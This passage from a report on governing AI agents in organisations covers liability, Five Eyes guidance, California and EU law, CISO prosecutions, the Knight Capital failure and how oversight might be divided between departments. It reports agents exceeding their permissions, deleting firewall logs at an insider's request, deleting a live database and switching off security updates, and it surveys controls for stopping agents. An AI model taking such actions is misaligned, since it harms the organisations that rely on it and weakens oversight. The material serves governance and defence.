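Liability, by contrast, depends largely on the contracts. Harlow Paper is still unpaid and will probably demand the money from the company, since its contract is with them. The company can then try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts often cap what a vendor has to pay. The company could therefore bear most of the loss even if the vendor's update was the largest single cause.

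Finding the causes may take weeks, but somebody has to call the bank on the first day. The company should therefore name the accountable people before it deploys the agent, and its contract with the vendor should state which changes the vendor must announce.

### The five-country guidance

The most authoritative public advice on these questions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance specifically about AI agents. The guidance divides the risks into five classes and illustrates each with a hypothetical case.

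| Class of risk | What it covers | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access and stolen identities | An attacker inherits a procurement agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only at the start | An attacker who controls a support agent's scheduling tool exploits old permissions, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds |
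| Behaviour | Actions that nobody foresaw, and manipulation | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them |
| Structural | Faults that spread through connected agents and tools | Agents overload the system by replanning, accept one another's false outputs and pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Actions that are hard to trace or explain | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error |

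The classes overlap. The agent that deleted the firewall logs had broader permissions than it needed, and the deletion would make its other actions harder to trace.

#### How the agencies treat accountability

In the payments example, separate agents plan the work, retrieve information and carry out the payment. Each handles only part of the task, and the logs are fragmented. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the organisation may be unable to explain the result, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. They also list other problems under accountability: plausible but made-up answers from models, tools that operate outside the monitored system, and logs so long and repetitive that reviewers can't find what matters.

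These are mostly traceability problems. Better logs would help the organisation find the faulty agent, but they wouldn't determine who answers for connecting three agents to the payment system. To settle that, the agencies recommend that organisations define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and clearly assign responsibility for errors. They also want designers or operators, and never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They don't recommend a particular person or department for any of these responsibilities.

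A company's policy can make the head of accounts payable answerable to her employer, but contracts and the law determine what the company owes Harlow Paper. So a company can't fully follow the advice to define legal accountability in a policy.

For investigations, the agencies suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding causes in the interactions between people, software and rules instead of stopping at one faulty part. Investigators using it on the Harlow Paper payment would probably identify the combination of broad permissions and a missing warning, either of which might have been harmless alone. The company would have a better list of things to fix, but someone would still have to decide who fixes them.

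#### AI security as part of cybersecurity

The agencies favour keeping AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks because AI systems are IT systems. They run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same attacks as other IT systems. An organisation can therefore apply methods it already uses, such as identity management and incident response, and avoid running two sets of controls that may conflict.

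This argument is strong for stolen tokens and insecure tools, but weaker for an agent that switches off security updates to keep a system running. That is a failure of judgement in a component that is working as built. The agencies partly acknowledge this difficulty, saying that gaps in security tools and immature standards add to the risk. Existing frameworks let an organisation record such a failure and provide a procedure for responding to it, but they were not designed to predict it.

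### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or eliminating the task may be safer.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what companies want agents to do. Invoices contain bank details, and customers' cases contain personal information. In the McKinsey survey, organisations most often reported scaling agents in IT, where work can involve access to live systems. Some security teams also go against this advice, or did before the agencies gave it. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) reports that around one in five CISOs use agents for high-value work such as analysing breaches at suppliers, repairing systems and containing attacks. An agent that wrongly isolates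 a server during an attack can take a business offline.

That figure is uncertain because the same report also found that only 6% of CISOs are using agentic AI and 39% are exploring it, though the questions may have been worded differently. The survey also dates from July and August 2025, so it can't show how organisations responded to the guidance.

The guidance is inconsistent about how strict the limit is. In the introduction, the agencies limit agents to low-risk tasks outright, but in the conclusion they advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks. They also recommend human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which organisations would hardly need if their agents never took such actions. The advice makes most sense as a starting point for organisations that haven't yet tested their controls. The agencies support this reading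 by tying their caution to the present state of security practices, evaluation methods and standards.

The advice doesn't define "low-risk", and the same task can carry different risks with different permissions. An agent that can pay any account is dangerous, while one that can pay only matched invoices, to known accounts and up to a daily total, can do far less harm, though it still reads sensitive data. A company could follow the spirit of the advice by limiting what an agent can do until its worst likely mistake is one the company can tolerate, then expanding its permissions as evidence accumulates. Someone should sign off on each expansion. Otherwise an agent may move from low-risk to high-risk work without anyone having decided to allow it.

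The guidance includes a disclaimer that it is general advice and should not be treated as legal advice. A claimant could still cite it to show what a careful organisation would have done.

### What binds deploying organisations

#### California

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

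Suppose a support agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger, and the customer sues in California. The new section covers the company that used the agent, the vendor that built it and the model provider, so none of them can use the agent's autonomy as a defense. The customer must still prove the case. California law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the new section doesn't create a separate right to compensation.

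Defendants also keep their other arguments and can present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The company could therefore point to a careless update by the vendor. The law firm Baker Botts describes accountability as shifting to those who built, modified or deployed the system. That is accurate, but the section sets no rule for dividing responsibility among them.

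A company barred from arguing that its agent acted by itself might argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which could partly restore the barred defence. Courts will have to separate the two arguments. The foreseeability argument will be harder to make now that five governments' cyber agencies have told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

#### The European Union

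The EU AI Act sets more detailed duties, but only for deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system in use. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months and inform the provider and the authorities if they identify a serious incident.

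These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Many companies will deploy agents well before then.

Most of the duties also would not apply to the invoice agent. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk even if it can only read CVs, while an agent with an administrator's password to the accounts system may not be. The five-country guidance instead ties risk to an agent's privileges. A company could overlook its most powerful agents if it uses only the EU's categories, or an agent that treats applicants unfairly if it considers only privileges.

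#### Brokerage firms in the United States

Some regulated firms already have to supervise the work they give to agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its rules whatever technology a firm uses. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. A firm that lets an agent write to clients must therefore supervise those messages.

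In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to involve a person, how to track agents' decisions and how to restrict their actions. These suggestions create no new obligations, but examiners may ask about these topics, and firms are still bound by their existing duty to supervise.

### Voluntary texts

Several other documents cover agents in more detail than these laws but aren't legally binding by themselves. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework comes closest to addressing the problem in the Harlow Paper case, because organisations that follow it would allocate responsibility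 both internally and with outside suppliers.

NIST's unfinished work on agent identity may help organisations show which agent acted and for whom, though this would provide traceability more than accountability.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from a non-profit software security foundation, describes threats such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as a further resource, and recommend using OWASP's work on generative AI to model threats. It helps a company decide what to test, but it isn't a standard the company can fully comply with, and it doesn't establish who is accountable when a test fails.

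A company can make voluntary texts binding through contracts. If the invoice company's contract requires the vendor to test for OWASP's ten threats before each update, the vendor breaches the contract if it doesn't test. The company should also define what counts as a test and who receives the results, because these lists specify neither.

### The CISO's own exposure

In Splunk's 2026 report, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries for Splunk, which sells security software. The question covered security incidents of every kind, so the rise can't be attributed to agents. Asked about agents, CISOs worried most about the effects of hallucinations, which 83% named. A lack of human oversight came second and legal liability for agents' actions third, according to Channel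 Dive.

The same survey found that 96% of CISOs were responsible for AI governance and risk management. "Responsible" may mean anything from making the final decision to sitting on a committee, and Splunk describes CISOs as taking part in committees with other departments. A CISO who only sits on a committee could be blamed for a decision they had no authority to make.

Two American cases give a better idea of the legal danger than the survey. Neither involved an AI agent.

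#### Joseph Sullivan and Uber

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's data security after an earlier breach. In October 2016, hackers took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the court's account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that presented the theft as authorised security research. By the same account, Sullivan helped draft the agreement, approved statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, and later gave Uber's new chief executive a false description of the breach.

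A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber security officer, of obstructing an FTC proceeding and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). An appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

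The jury convicted Sullivan for the cover-up, not for failing to stop the hackers. Two of the appeal court's conclusions matter for anyone handling an incident involving an agent. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to inform the FTC, but the court was satisfied that the jury would also have found that he caused Uber to stay silent when Uber did have that duty. The court also held that Uber could not make the intrusion lawful by authorising it afterwards. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's system should expect similar trouble if it later tries to call the break-in agreed testing.

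#### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer (CISO), Timothy Brown. The law firm Alston & Bird calls it the SEC's first formal action against a CISO. The allegations concerned SolarWinds' statements about its security practices and its disclosures after attackers compromised its Orion software (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*).

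The judge rejected much of the case, including the argument that rules on internal accounting controls extend to cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the surviving claims against Brown concerned a public statement about the company's security, which he had allegedly promoted. On 20 November 2025, before any trial, the SEC agreed to drop the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

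The dismissal makes a similar action look less likely for now, but CISOs should still be careful about what they tell customers and investors about agents. As Zhao's example shows, a claim that a person approves every external email is hard to support. A CISO who approves that claim without the records to back it takes on a risk that the agent's owner does not.

Pressure from colleagues can make this worse. In Splunk's *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025), 21% of CISOs said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance issue. Two cases are too few to predict how courts will treat incidents involving agents, but in both, the CISO got into trouble for what he allegedly said or concealed. A CISO who promptly reports an agent's failure and keeps a written record of who accepted the risk of deploying it is probably safer than one who helps conceal the failure.

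## Should security teams own agent governance?

A CISO who may take the blame for an agent's failure has good reason to ask whether governing agents should be the security team's job at all. The argument that it should has five premises:

1. Agents act with the organisation's authority, as employees and other insiders do.
2. An unintended action does the same harm whether an attacker or the agent caused it, and responders often can't tell which at first.
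3. The controls that keep agents within bounds are mostly security controls.
4. Security teams can watch systems continuously and have the authority to stop them.
5. No other function is better placed.

These premises most directly support the modest reading of the claim, in which the security team only builds and runs the controls. The ambitious reading, in which the team also decides what agents should do, would further require that the team be the best placed to make those decisions.

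### Who makes the argument

Security practitioners mostly take a position between the two readings. Kale argues that governing agents needs no new discipline, because it applies familiar security principles to a new kind of actor. The five-country guidance takes much the same view. Addington (2026) goes further in *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, arguing that governance rather than detection is now the hard work of the security operations centre (SOC), the group that watches for attacks and responds to them. But he still expects the CISO to share accountability with the platform owner and a model-risk function like those in banks.

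James Robinson, CISO of the security vendor Netskope, writes in Security Management's *3 Non-Negotiables for CISOs in the Agentic Era* (2026) that developers can create and change agents within minutes, while governance committees can be too slow to react. He therefore wants security teams to enforce policy automatically as agents run.

Much of the supporting data comes from companies that sell a remedy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations and 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells agent security, commissioned the survey of 445 IT and security professionals (Zenity, 2026). The alliance ran another survey for the vendor Token Security, in which nearly two-thirds of the 418 respondents'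 organisations had incidents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The difference between the two incident rates suggests that such figures depend heavily on how the questions define an incident and who answers them.

A vendor's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the case for controlling agents doesn't depend on these surveys. Replit's agent deleted a live database and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, whatever the true rate of incidents. The surveys are weaker support for giving that job to security teams, since they mainly asked the people who would get it. Those who recommend other arrangements have interests too. Consultancies sell advice on sharing the work between departments, and certification bodies sell audits of the result.

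### Agents as insiders

McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* describes agents as "digital insiders" that hold varying levels of privilege and can cause harm by accident or when compromised. Some agents fit this description almost literally, because they operate under a human user's identity. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, an identity vendor, financed the survey and helped write it. Agents operated under a human user's identity at 31% of organisations and used shared or generic accounts at 43% (respondents could give more than one answer).

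Amazon Web Services similarly advises treating an agent like a new hire on probation, according to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026). People approve the agent's actions at first, then give it more freedom as it proves reliable, and can take that freedom back. The advice comes from a company report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations.

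Probation works less well for agents than for people because a model upgrade can change an agent overnight, as Li and colleagues' results for successive OpenAI models showed. The company should therefore restart the probation after each upgrade. The threat of dismissal or prosecution also deters people but can't deter software. And while a careless clerk is only one employee, a hundred copies of a faulty agent may all make the same mistake on the same morning.

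Comparing agents to insiders supports giving security teams only part of agent governance. A security team controls what a clerk can access and investigates suspected misuse, but the clerk's manager assigns the work and judges its quality. If agents are like insiders, the security team should control their access and the business should manage their work.

### The same harm from different causes

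If a customer's medical details reach a stranger, the harm to the customer is the same whether an attacker or a misread instruction caused the leak. The company has to contain the leak before it knows the cause, and it may not know whether a person or an agent was responsible. In Baron's survey, only 32% of organisations could very clearly distinguish the two in their records. It makes sense for one team to receive the first report of a leak, and at most companies the security team already does.

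That team would need to change how it investigates. Robinson points out that incident response developed around human behaviour, such as someone clicking a bad link. With an agent, investigators also need the records from the harness and the gateway.

Many harmful agent actions never prompt a call to the security team. McKinsey describes an agent that processes credit data and wrongly records short-term debt as income. Other agents use that figure to score the applicant and approve a risky loan. Nobody has broken in, and every agent may have stayed within its permissions. A credit officer is much more likely than a security analyst to notice the error.

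The same is true of an agent that screens job applicants and marks down anyone with a career gap. This might unfairly exclude parents who took time off to raise children, but the access logs would look normal. Security training doesn't normally teach people to recognise indirect discrimination, check a loan calculation or decide whether a contract is lawful. The security team could still stop the agent once someone reported the problem, so human resources, credit and legal staff would need to test the agent's work and know whom to call. The premise is therefore strong for leaks, deletions and unauthorised payments, but weak for harm that builds up through ordinary-looking decisions.

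### What counts as a security control

Kale supports the claim that security already has the right controls by matching the work to the subjects in ISC2's main security certification:

| Work on agents | Existing security subject |
|---|---|
| Identity and sponsorship | Identity and access management |
| Monitoring, escalation and response | Security operations |
| Safe boundaries for execution | Security architecture and engineering |
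| Authority, ownership and acceptable risk | Security and risk management |
| Connecting agents to live systems | Software development security |

Security expertise is a convincing match for agent governance except on questions of authority, ownership and acceptable risk. Someone who has studied security and risk management knows how to record a company's decision about a risk and apply it. But they can't tell from that knowledge whether the invoice agent should be allowed to renew subscriptions, or whether the threshold for approval should be $10,000 or $50,000.

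Only the business owner can say what the company wants from the agent, and most controls can't work without that information. Baron found that organisations most often protected high-impact actions with policy restrictions (59%) and human approval (53%). These controls require someone to write the policy and an approver who knows enough about the action to judge it.

The security team can reply that it doesn't need to know the intention if it can make the owner state it. It can withhold the agent's credentials until the head of accounts payable has written down which payments the agent may make, and have the gateway refuse everything else. This is probably the most useful thing a security team can do about vague intentions, but it depends on the business answering. The CISO of a large Japanese financial group told Deloitte that many organisations have never clearly defined how much cyber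 risk they will accept. If the business doesn't answer and the security team sets the limits itself, the team is making business decisions that nobody gave it responsibility for.

### Analysts as supervisors

If security teams are to watch and stop agents, their staff must be able to do a new kind of work. In Kale's account, an analyst used to investigate an alert and decide whether to isolate a machine. Now an agent may do both, and the analyst reviews whether its decision was within scope and whether it referred the right cases to a person. He considers this a different mental task that calls for different training, tools and authority. In design reviews he has attended, someone asks who owns the decision when the agent carries out a containment action, and nobody answers.

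Cisco describes a similar shift, in which people set objectives and limits and agents do the work within them. Addington expects analysts to keep the judgements that are hardest to automate, such as what to do when a model is confident but the business context is unclear.

These accounts are mainly about agents that security teams use for their own work. An analyst who has isolated hundreds of machines can judge whether an agent was right to isolate another, but has no comparable experience with supplier payments. Kale's argument therefore supports having security teams oversee defensive agents more than it supports having them oversee other departments' agents.

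#### People and skills

Security teams also lack skills they need. Kale cites ISC2's 2025 workforce study, in which 95% of respondents reported at least one skills need and 59% described their needs as critical or significant. AI was the most common need, reported by 41%. In a later ISC2 study, only 34% said their organisation already had the right number of people.

Employers are trying to hire people with these skills. According to Cisco, 28.5% of cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 countries asked for AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, twice the share a year earlier. The advertisements don't show whether anyone suitable applied. In Cisco's survey of security leaders, only 25% chose people as an investment priority, far fewer than chose AI-powered defence. Meanwhile, large organisations are expanding their use of agents, as Tinkoff and colleagues found, so there is more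 to supervise.

Other departments are short of staff too. The *AI Governance Profession Report* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found that only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. A shortage this widespread is a reason to reduce the work, with fixed rules and narrower permissions, before arguing over which department should do it.

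#### Authority to stop an agent

The ability to stop an agent is less common than the premise suggests. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35% were moderately confident. About half said they would disable the agent's identity or revoke its session tokens, 42% would shut down the environment it runs in, and 7% had no clear way to revoke its access.

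An analyst also needs permission to use these methods. If she stops an agent that takes customers' orders, the company loses sales, and at three in the morning she may not be able to reach anyone authorized to accept that loss. Deloitte recommends a map of decision rights that records who can approve an agent and who can pause or restrict it. The company therefore has to give the security team explicit authority over agents, because the ability to disable an account doesn't confer it.

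#### Controls that drive people away

A team that can refuse agents can also make things worse by refusing too often or deciding too slowly. Some organisations in the Amazon Web Services interviews reviewed AI projects through processes designed for six-month IT programmes. Markovic reports that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. They may then use tools that the company doesn't know about and the gateway can't control.

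Cisco cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which breaches cost organisations with high levels of unapproved AI an average of $670,000 more than they cost other organisations. The unapproved tools may not have caused all of the difference, since organisations that overlook them may have other weaknesses.

Security teams can avoid delaying projects by making most reviews quick. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses a classification tree based on whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so a team with a low-risk project could learn what it has to do without waiting for a meeting. Slow reviews would cause the same trouble if a committee or a legal department ran them, so the objection is to bad process more than to security ownership.

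### The precedent of algorithmic trading

Financial firms authorized software to act for them long before language models could use tools. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, placed millions of unintended orders.

The SEC (2013) traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved code in its order router and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in the router incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the broken function. The router no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

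By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had unwanted net holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in another 74, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

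There was no attacker, and Knight's router had full authority to trade. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails identifying an error to a group of staff, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts.

#### Who must control the safeguards

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. The rule requires a firm to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

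The firm must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible for the result. It may not hand over the financial limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give its staff's views, explain that only the firm may adjust the controls during the trading day. The firm may use another company's software if it checks it properly and keeps control of it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding them, or let a trading venue set their limits.

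A company that rents an agent could adopt the same principle. The provider may supply the software that enforces a payment limit, but the company should understand how it works and be the only one able to change the limit.

#### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Knight's router and an office agent both act with the organisation's authority, faster than people can watch, and can do great harm without an attacker. The best protection for both is a limit outside the program, at the last point before an action takes effect. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control at that point to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It also found that Knight, in its annual review, had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking how the router itself might fail. A company could make the same mistake by testing its gateway thoroughly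 but never asking what its agent might do within the rules.

The comparison is weaker for actions that numbers don't describe. A program can recognise an absurd order from its price, size and buyer or seller, but an email that promises a customer a refund has no such fields to check. A trading firm also sends its orders through a few known connections to markets, whereas an office agent may act through dozens of tools. Regulators can fine a brokerage that neglects its controls, but most companies that deploy agents have no equivalent rule to follow.

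Trading rules don't settle which department should have the job, either. Rule 15c3-5 gives control to the firm and requires the chief executive to certify it, but doesn't mention a security team. According to the SEC's staff, setting a limit takes reasonable business judgement. A related rule for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives calls for risk managers who are independent from, or senior to, the traders who create the risk. Knight failed at installing software and limiting financial exposure, which are jobs for engineers and risk managers. The precedent strongly supports independent limits on automated action, but not making the security team their owner.

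### Whether another function is better placed

Privacy departments also have a serious claim to own agent governance. IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy’s desk* argues that much of the work builds on what privacy professionals have done for years, such as assessing how automated decisions affect people. Privacy departments are strong on fairness and legality, where security teams are weak. But they don't usually have staff watching systems at night or the means to revoke a credential.

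Some companies also have no CISO to give the job to. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, and only 49% reported having the role, up from 31% in 2023. Companies without a CISO may still have a security team under a different executive, but its head would have less standing to overrule a business unit.

So no other function is better placed than security to enforce limits on agents and stop them, but several are better placed to judge what the agents should do. It is therefore worth comparing complete arrangements for dividing this work instead of looking for a single best department.

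| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The security team owns agent governance | The people who detect a problem can stop it | They may not know what the business wanted, and may refuse too much |
| A central AI governance office owns it | One policy, with legal, privacy and technical advice in one place | It can become a queue, and may have no way to stop an agent |
| Business or platform teams own it | They know the purpose and can act quickly | They have reasons to see their own agents as safe, and controls vary between teams |
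| Several functions split it | Each decision goes to people who understand it | Work can fall between them |

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) identifies a danger in leaving everything to one owner. At most of the organisations it describes, the executive who decides to bring in an AI tool also answers for its failures, so has an incentive to judge it low-risk, and no second function is in a position to disagree. This objection applies equally whether the owner is a CISO or a head of sales. Schellman, which sells audits, would still keep one executive ultimately accountable, but with advice from the other departments.

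The usual model for splitting responsibility is the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks from day to day. The second is specialists who set standards, give advice and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which reports independently to the board. For agents, business owners and platform engineers would be in the first line, and security, privacy and legal staff mostly in the second.

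The security team is only partly in the second line, because it often runs the gateway as well as writing the standard the gateway must meet. A large company can give these jobs to different groups within the team, or have platform engineers run the gateway to the security team's specification. In a small company, the same three security staff may do both jobs, and someone outside the team would need to check their work.

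Deloitte recommends a simpler split in which each important use of AI has a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight. The CISO would help define controls and escalation without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome". McKinsey likewise wants a central record of who in the business, IT and security owns each use.

### The invoice agent under a split

The table follows the invoice agent from proposal to retirement in a company that divides the work in this way.

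| Stage | Who decides | Who enforces | Who checks | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The head of accounts payable sets its purpose and limits | Security withholds credentials until she has written them down | Legal and privacy staff review its contracts and data | The finance director, by refusing the risk |
| Trial | The head of accounts payable chooses which payments need approval | Platform engineers run the agent and security runs the gateway | Accounts staff compare every payment with its invoice | The head of accounts payable or security |
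| Normal use | The head of accounts payable handles exceptions within her limits | The gateway and payment system | Security watches for misuse, accounts staff sample payments, and internal audit reviews both | The security analyst on duty or the head of accounts payable |
| Incident | Security decides how to contain it, and finance how to repair the payments | Security revokes the credentials | Security and finance investigate together | The analyst on duty, without asking first |
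| Model upgrade | The head of accounts payable accepts or rejects the new version | Platform engineers keep the old version until tests finish | Security repeats its attacks and accounts staff repeat the trial | Either of them, by failing the tests |
| Retirement | The head of accounts payable | Security removes every credential | Internal audit confirms that none still works | Already stopped |

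Disagreements will test this arrangement more than routine work will. Suppose the head of accounts payable wants to raise the payment limit from $10,000 to $50,000 at the end of the year, and the security team objects. She knows how many invoices are waiting, and the team knows how an attacker could use the higher limit. Neither should be able to overrule the other. The finance director, who would have to explain a large loss to the board, should hear both sides and record the decision.

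Stopping and restarting the agent need different rules. The analyst should be able to stop it alone, because a day's delay in paying suppliers costs less than a series of payments to a thief. Restarting it should require agreement from security, which can confirm that the fault is gone, and from the head of accounts payable, who can confirm that the agent is doing the right work again.

The split may also lead everyone to expect someone else to act. Knight's 97 emails went to a group, and no one in it treated them as something to act on. Each alarm about the invoice agent should therefore go to a named person on duty, then to a deputy if that person doesn't respond within a few minutes.

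### Who has the job now

Surveys don't agree on who governs AI, partly because they ask different people about different tasks.

| Source | Question | Answers | Who took part, and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Who mainly decides how agents log in and gain access? | Security 28%, development or engineering 21%, IT 19%, identity team 9%, no clear owner 9% | 228 IT and security professionals; Aembit, an identity vendor |
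| Baron | Who is responsible for an agent's unintended action? | Security or IT 28%, development or engineering 25%, business or product owner 18%, unsure 15% | As above |
| Schellman | Who decides on buying and adopting AI? | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% | Sample not stated in its summary; Schellman, an audit firm |

Baron's figures are the only ones in the table specifically about agents. Security was the most common answer for both access and unintended actions, but it was well short of a majority. Only 18% made the business or product owner responsible for an unintended action, though that person is the most likely to know what the agent was for.

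IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), produced with the AI governance vendor Credo AI, asked which functions have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance. Privacy came first at 57%, followed by legal (55%), security (53%) and IT (52%). These shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that most organisations spread the work over several departments.

People also tend to report that their own profession is responsible for AI governance. Nearly all the CISOs in Splunk's survey said they were responsible for it, while IAPP found that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance duties. Both findings can be true, since many CISOs and privacy professionals may sit on the same committees.

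### Whether the choice of owner changes the results

No published data show that organisations have fewer agent incidents when security teams are in charge. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) compares chief AI officers, existing executives with wider duties, governance councils and ownership by business units. It finds little evidence that any of them consistently outperforms the others or is best at preventing failures. BSI sells certification and training that a company can use with any of these arrangements, so the finding suits its business, but no other survey in this report contradicts it.

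Some evidence links having a clear owner to better governance. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores organisations on a four-level maturity scale. According to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, those with a function clearly accountable for responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8. The link is partly circular, because governance is one of the things the score measures. Careful organisations may also both appoint owners and do everything else better. The comparison is between having an owner and having none, so it does not show whether the owner should be in security.

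IAPP's report comes closer to comparing departments. Where the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that they could comply with the EU AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. But confidence is weak evidence of actual compliance, and privacy staff may simply know the Act better. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that 67% of companies give primary responsibility to privacy, which appears to be a misreading of the same figure.

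According to Cisco, IBM's breach study found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic access controls for AI. This is a hint that controls matter more than which department runs them. But Cisco doesn't report how many organisations without an incident also lacked these controls, and if nearly all did, the figure would mean little.

A company can learn more about how well it divides this work from its own measurements than from a survey. Deloitte suggests measuring the share of agents with an owner, the share with only the access they need, the time it takes to revoke an agent's access, and the time to detect and contain an incident. If the head of accounts payable takes two days to answer questions about the invoice agent's limits, or the analyst on duty needs an hour to find someone who will let her stop the agent, the company has found a fault in how it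 divides the work.
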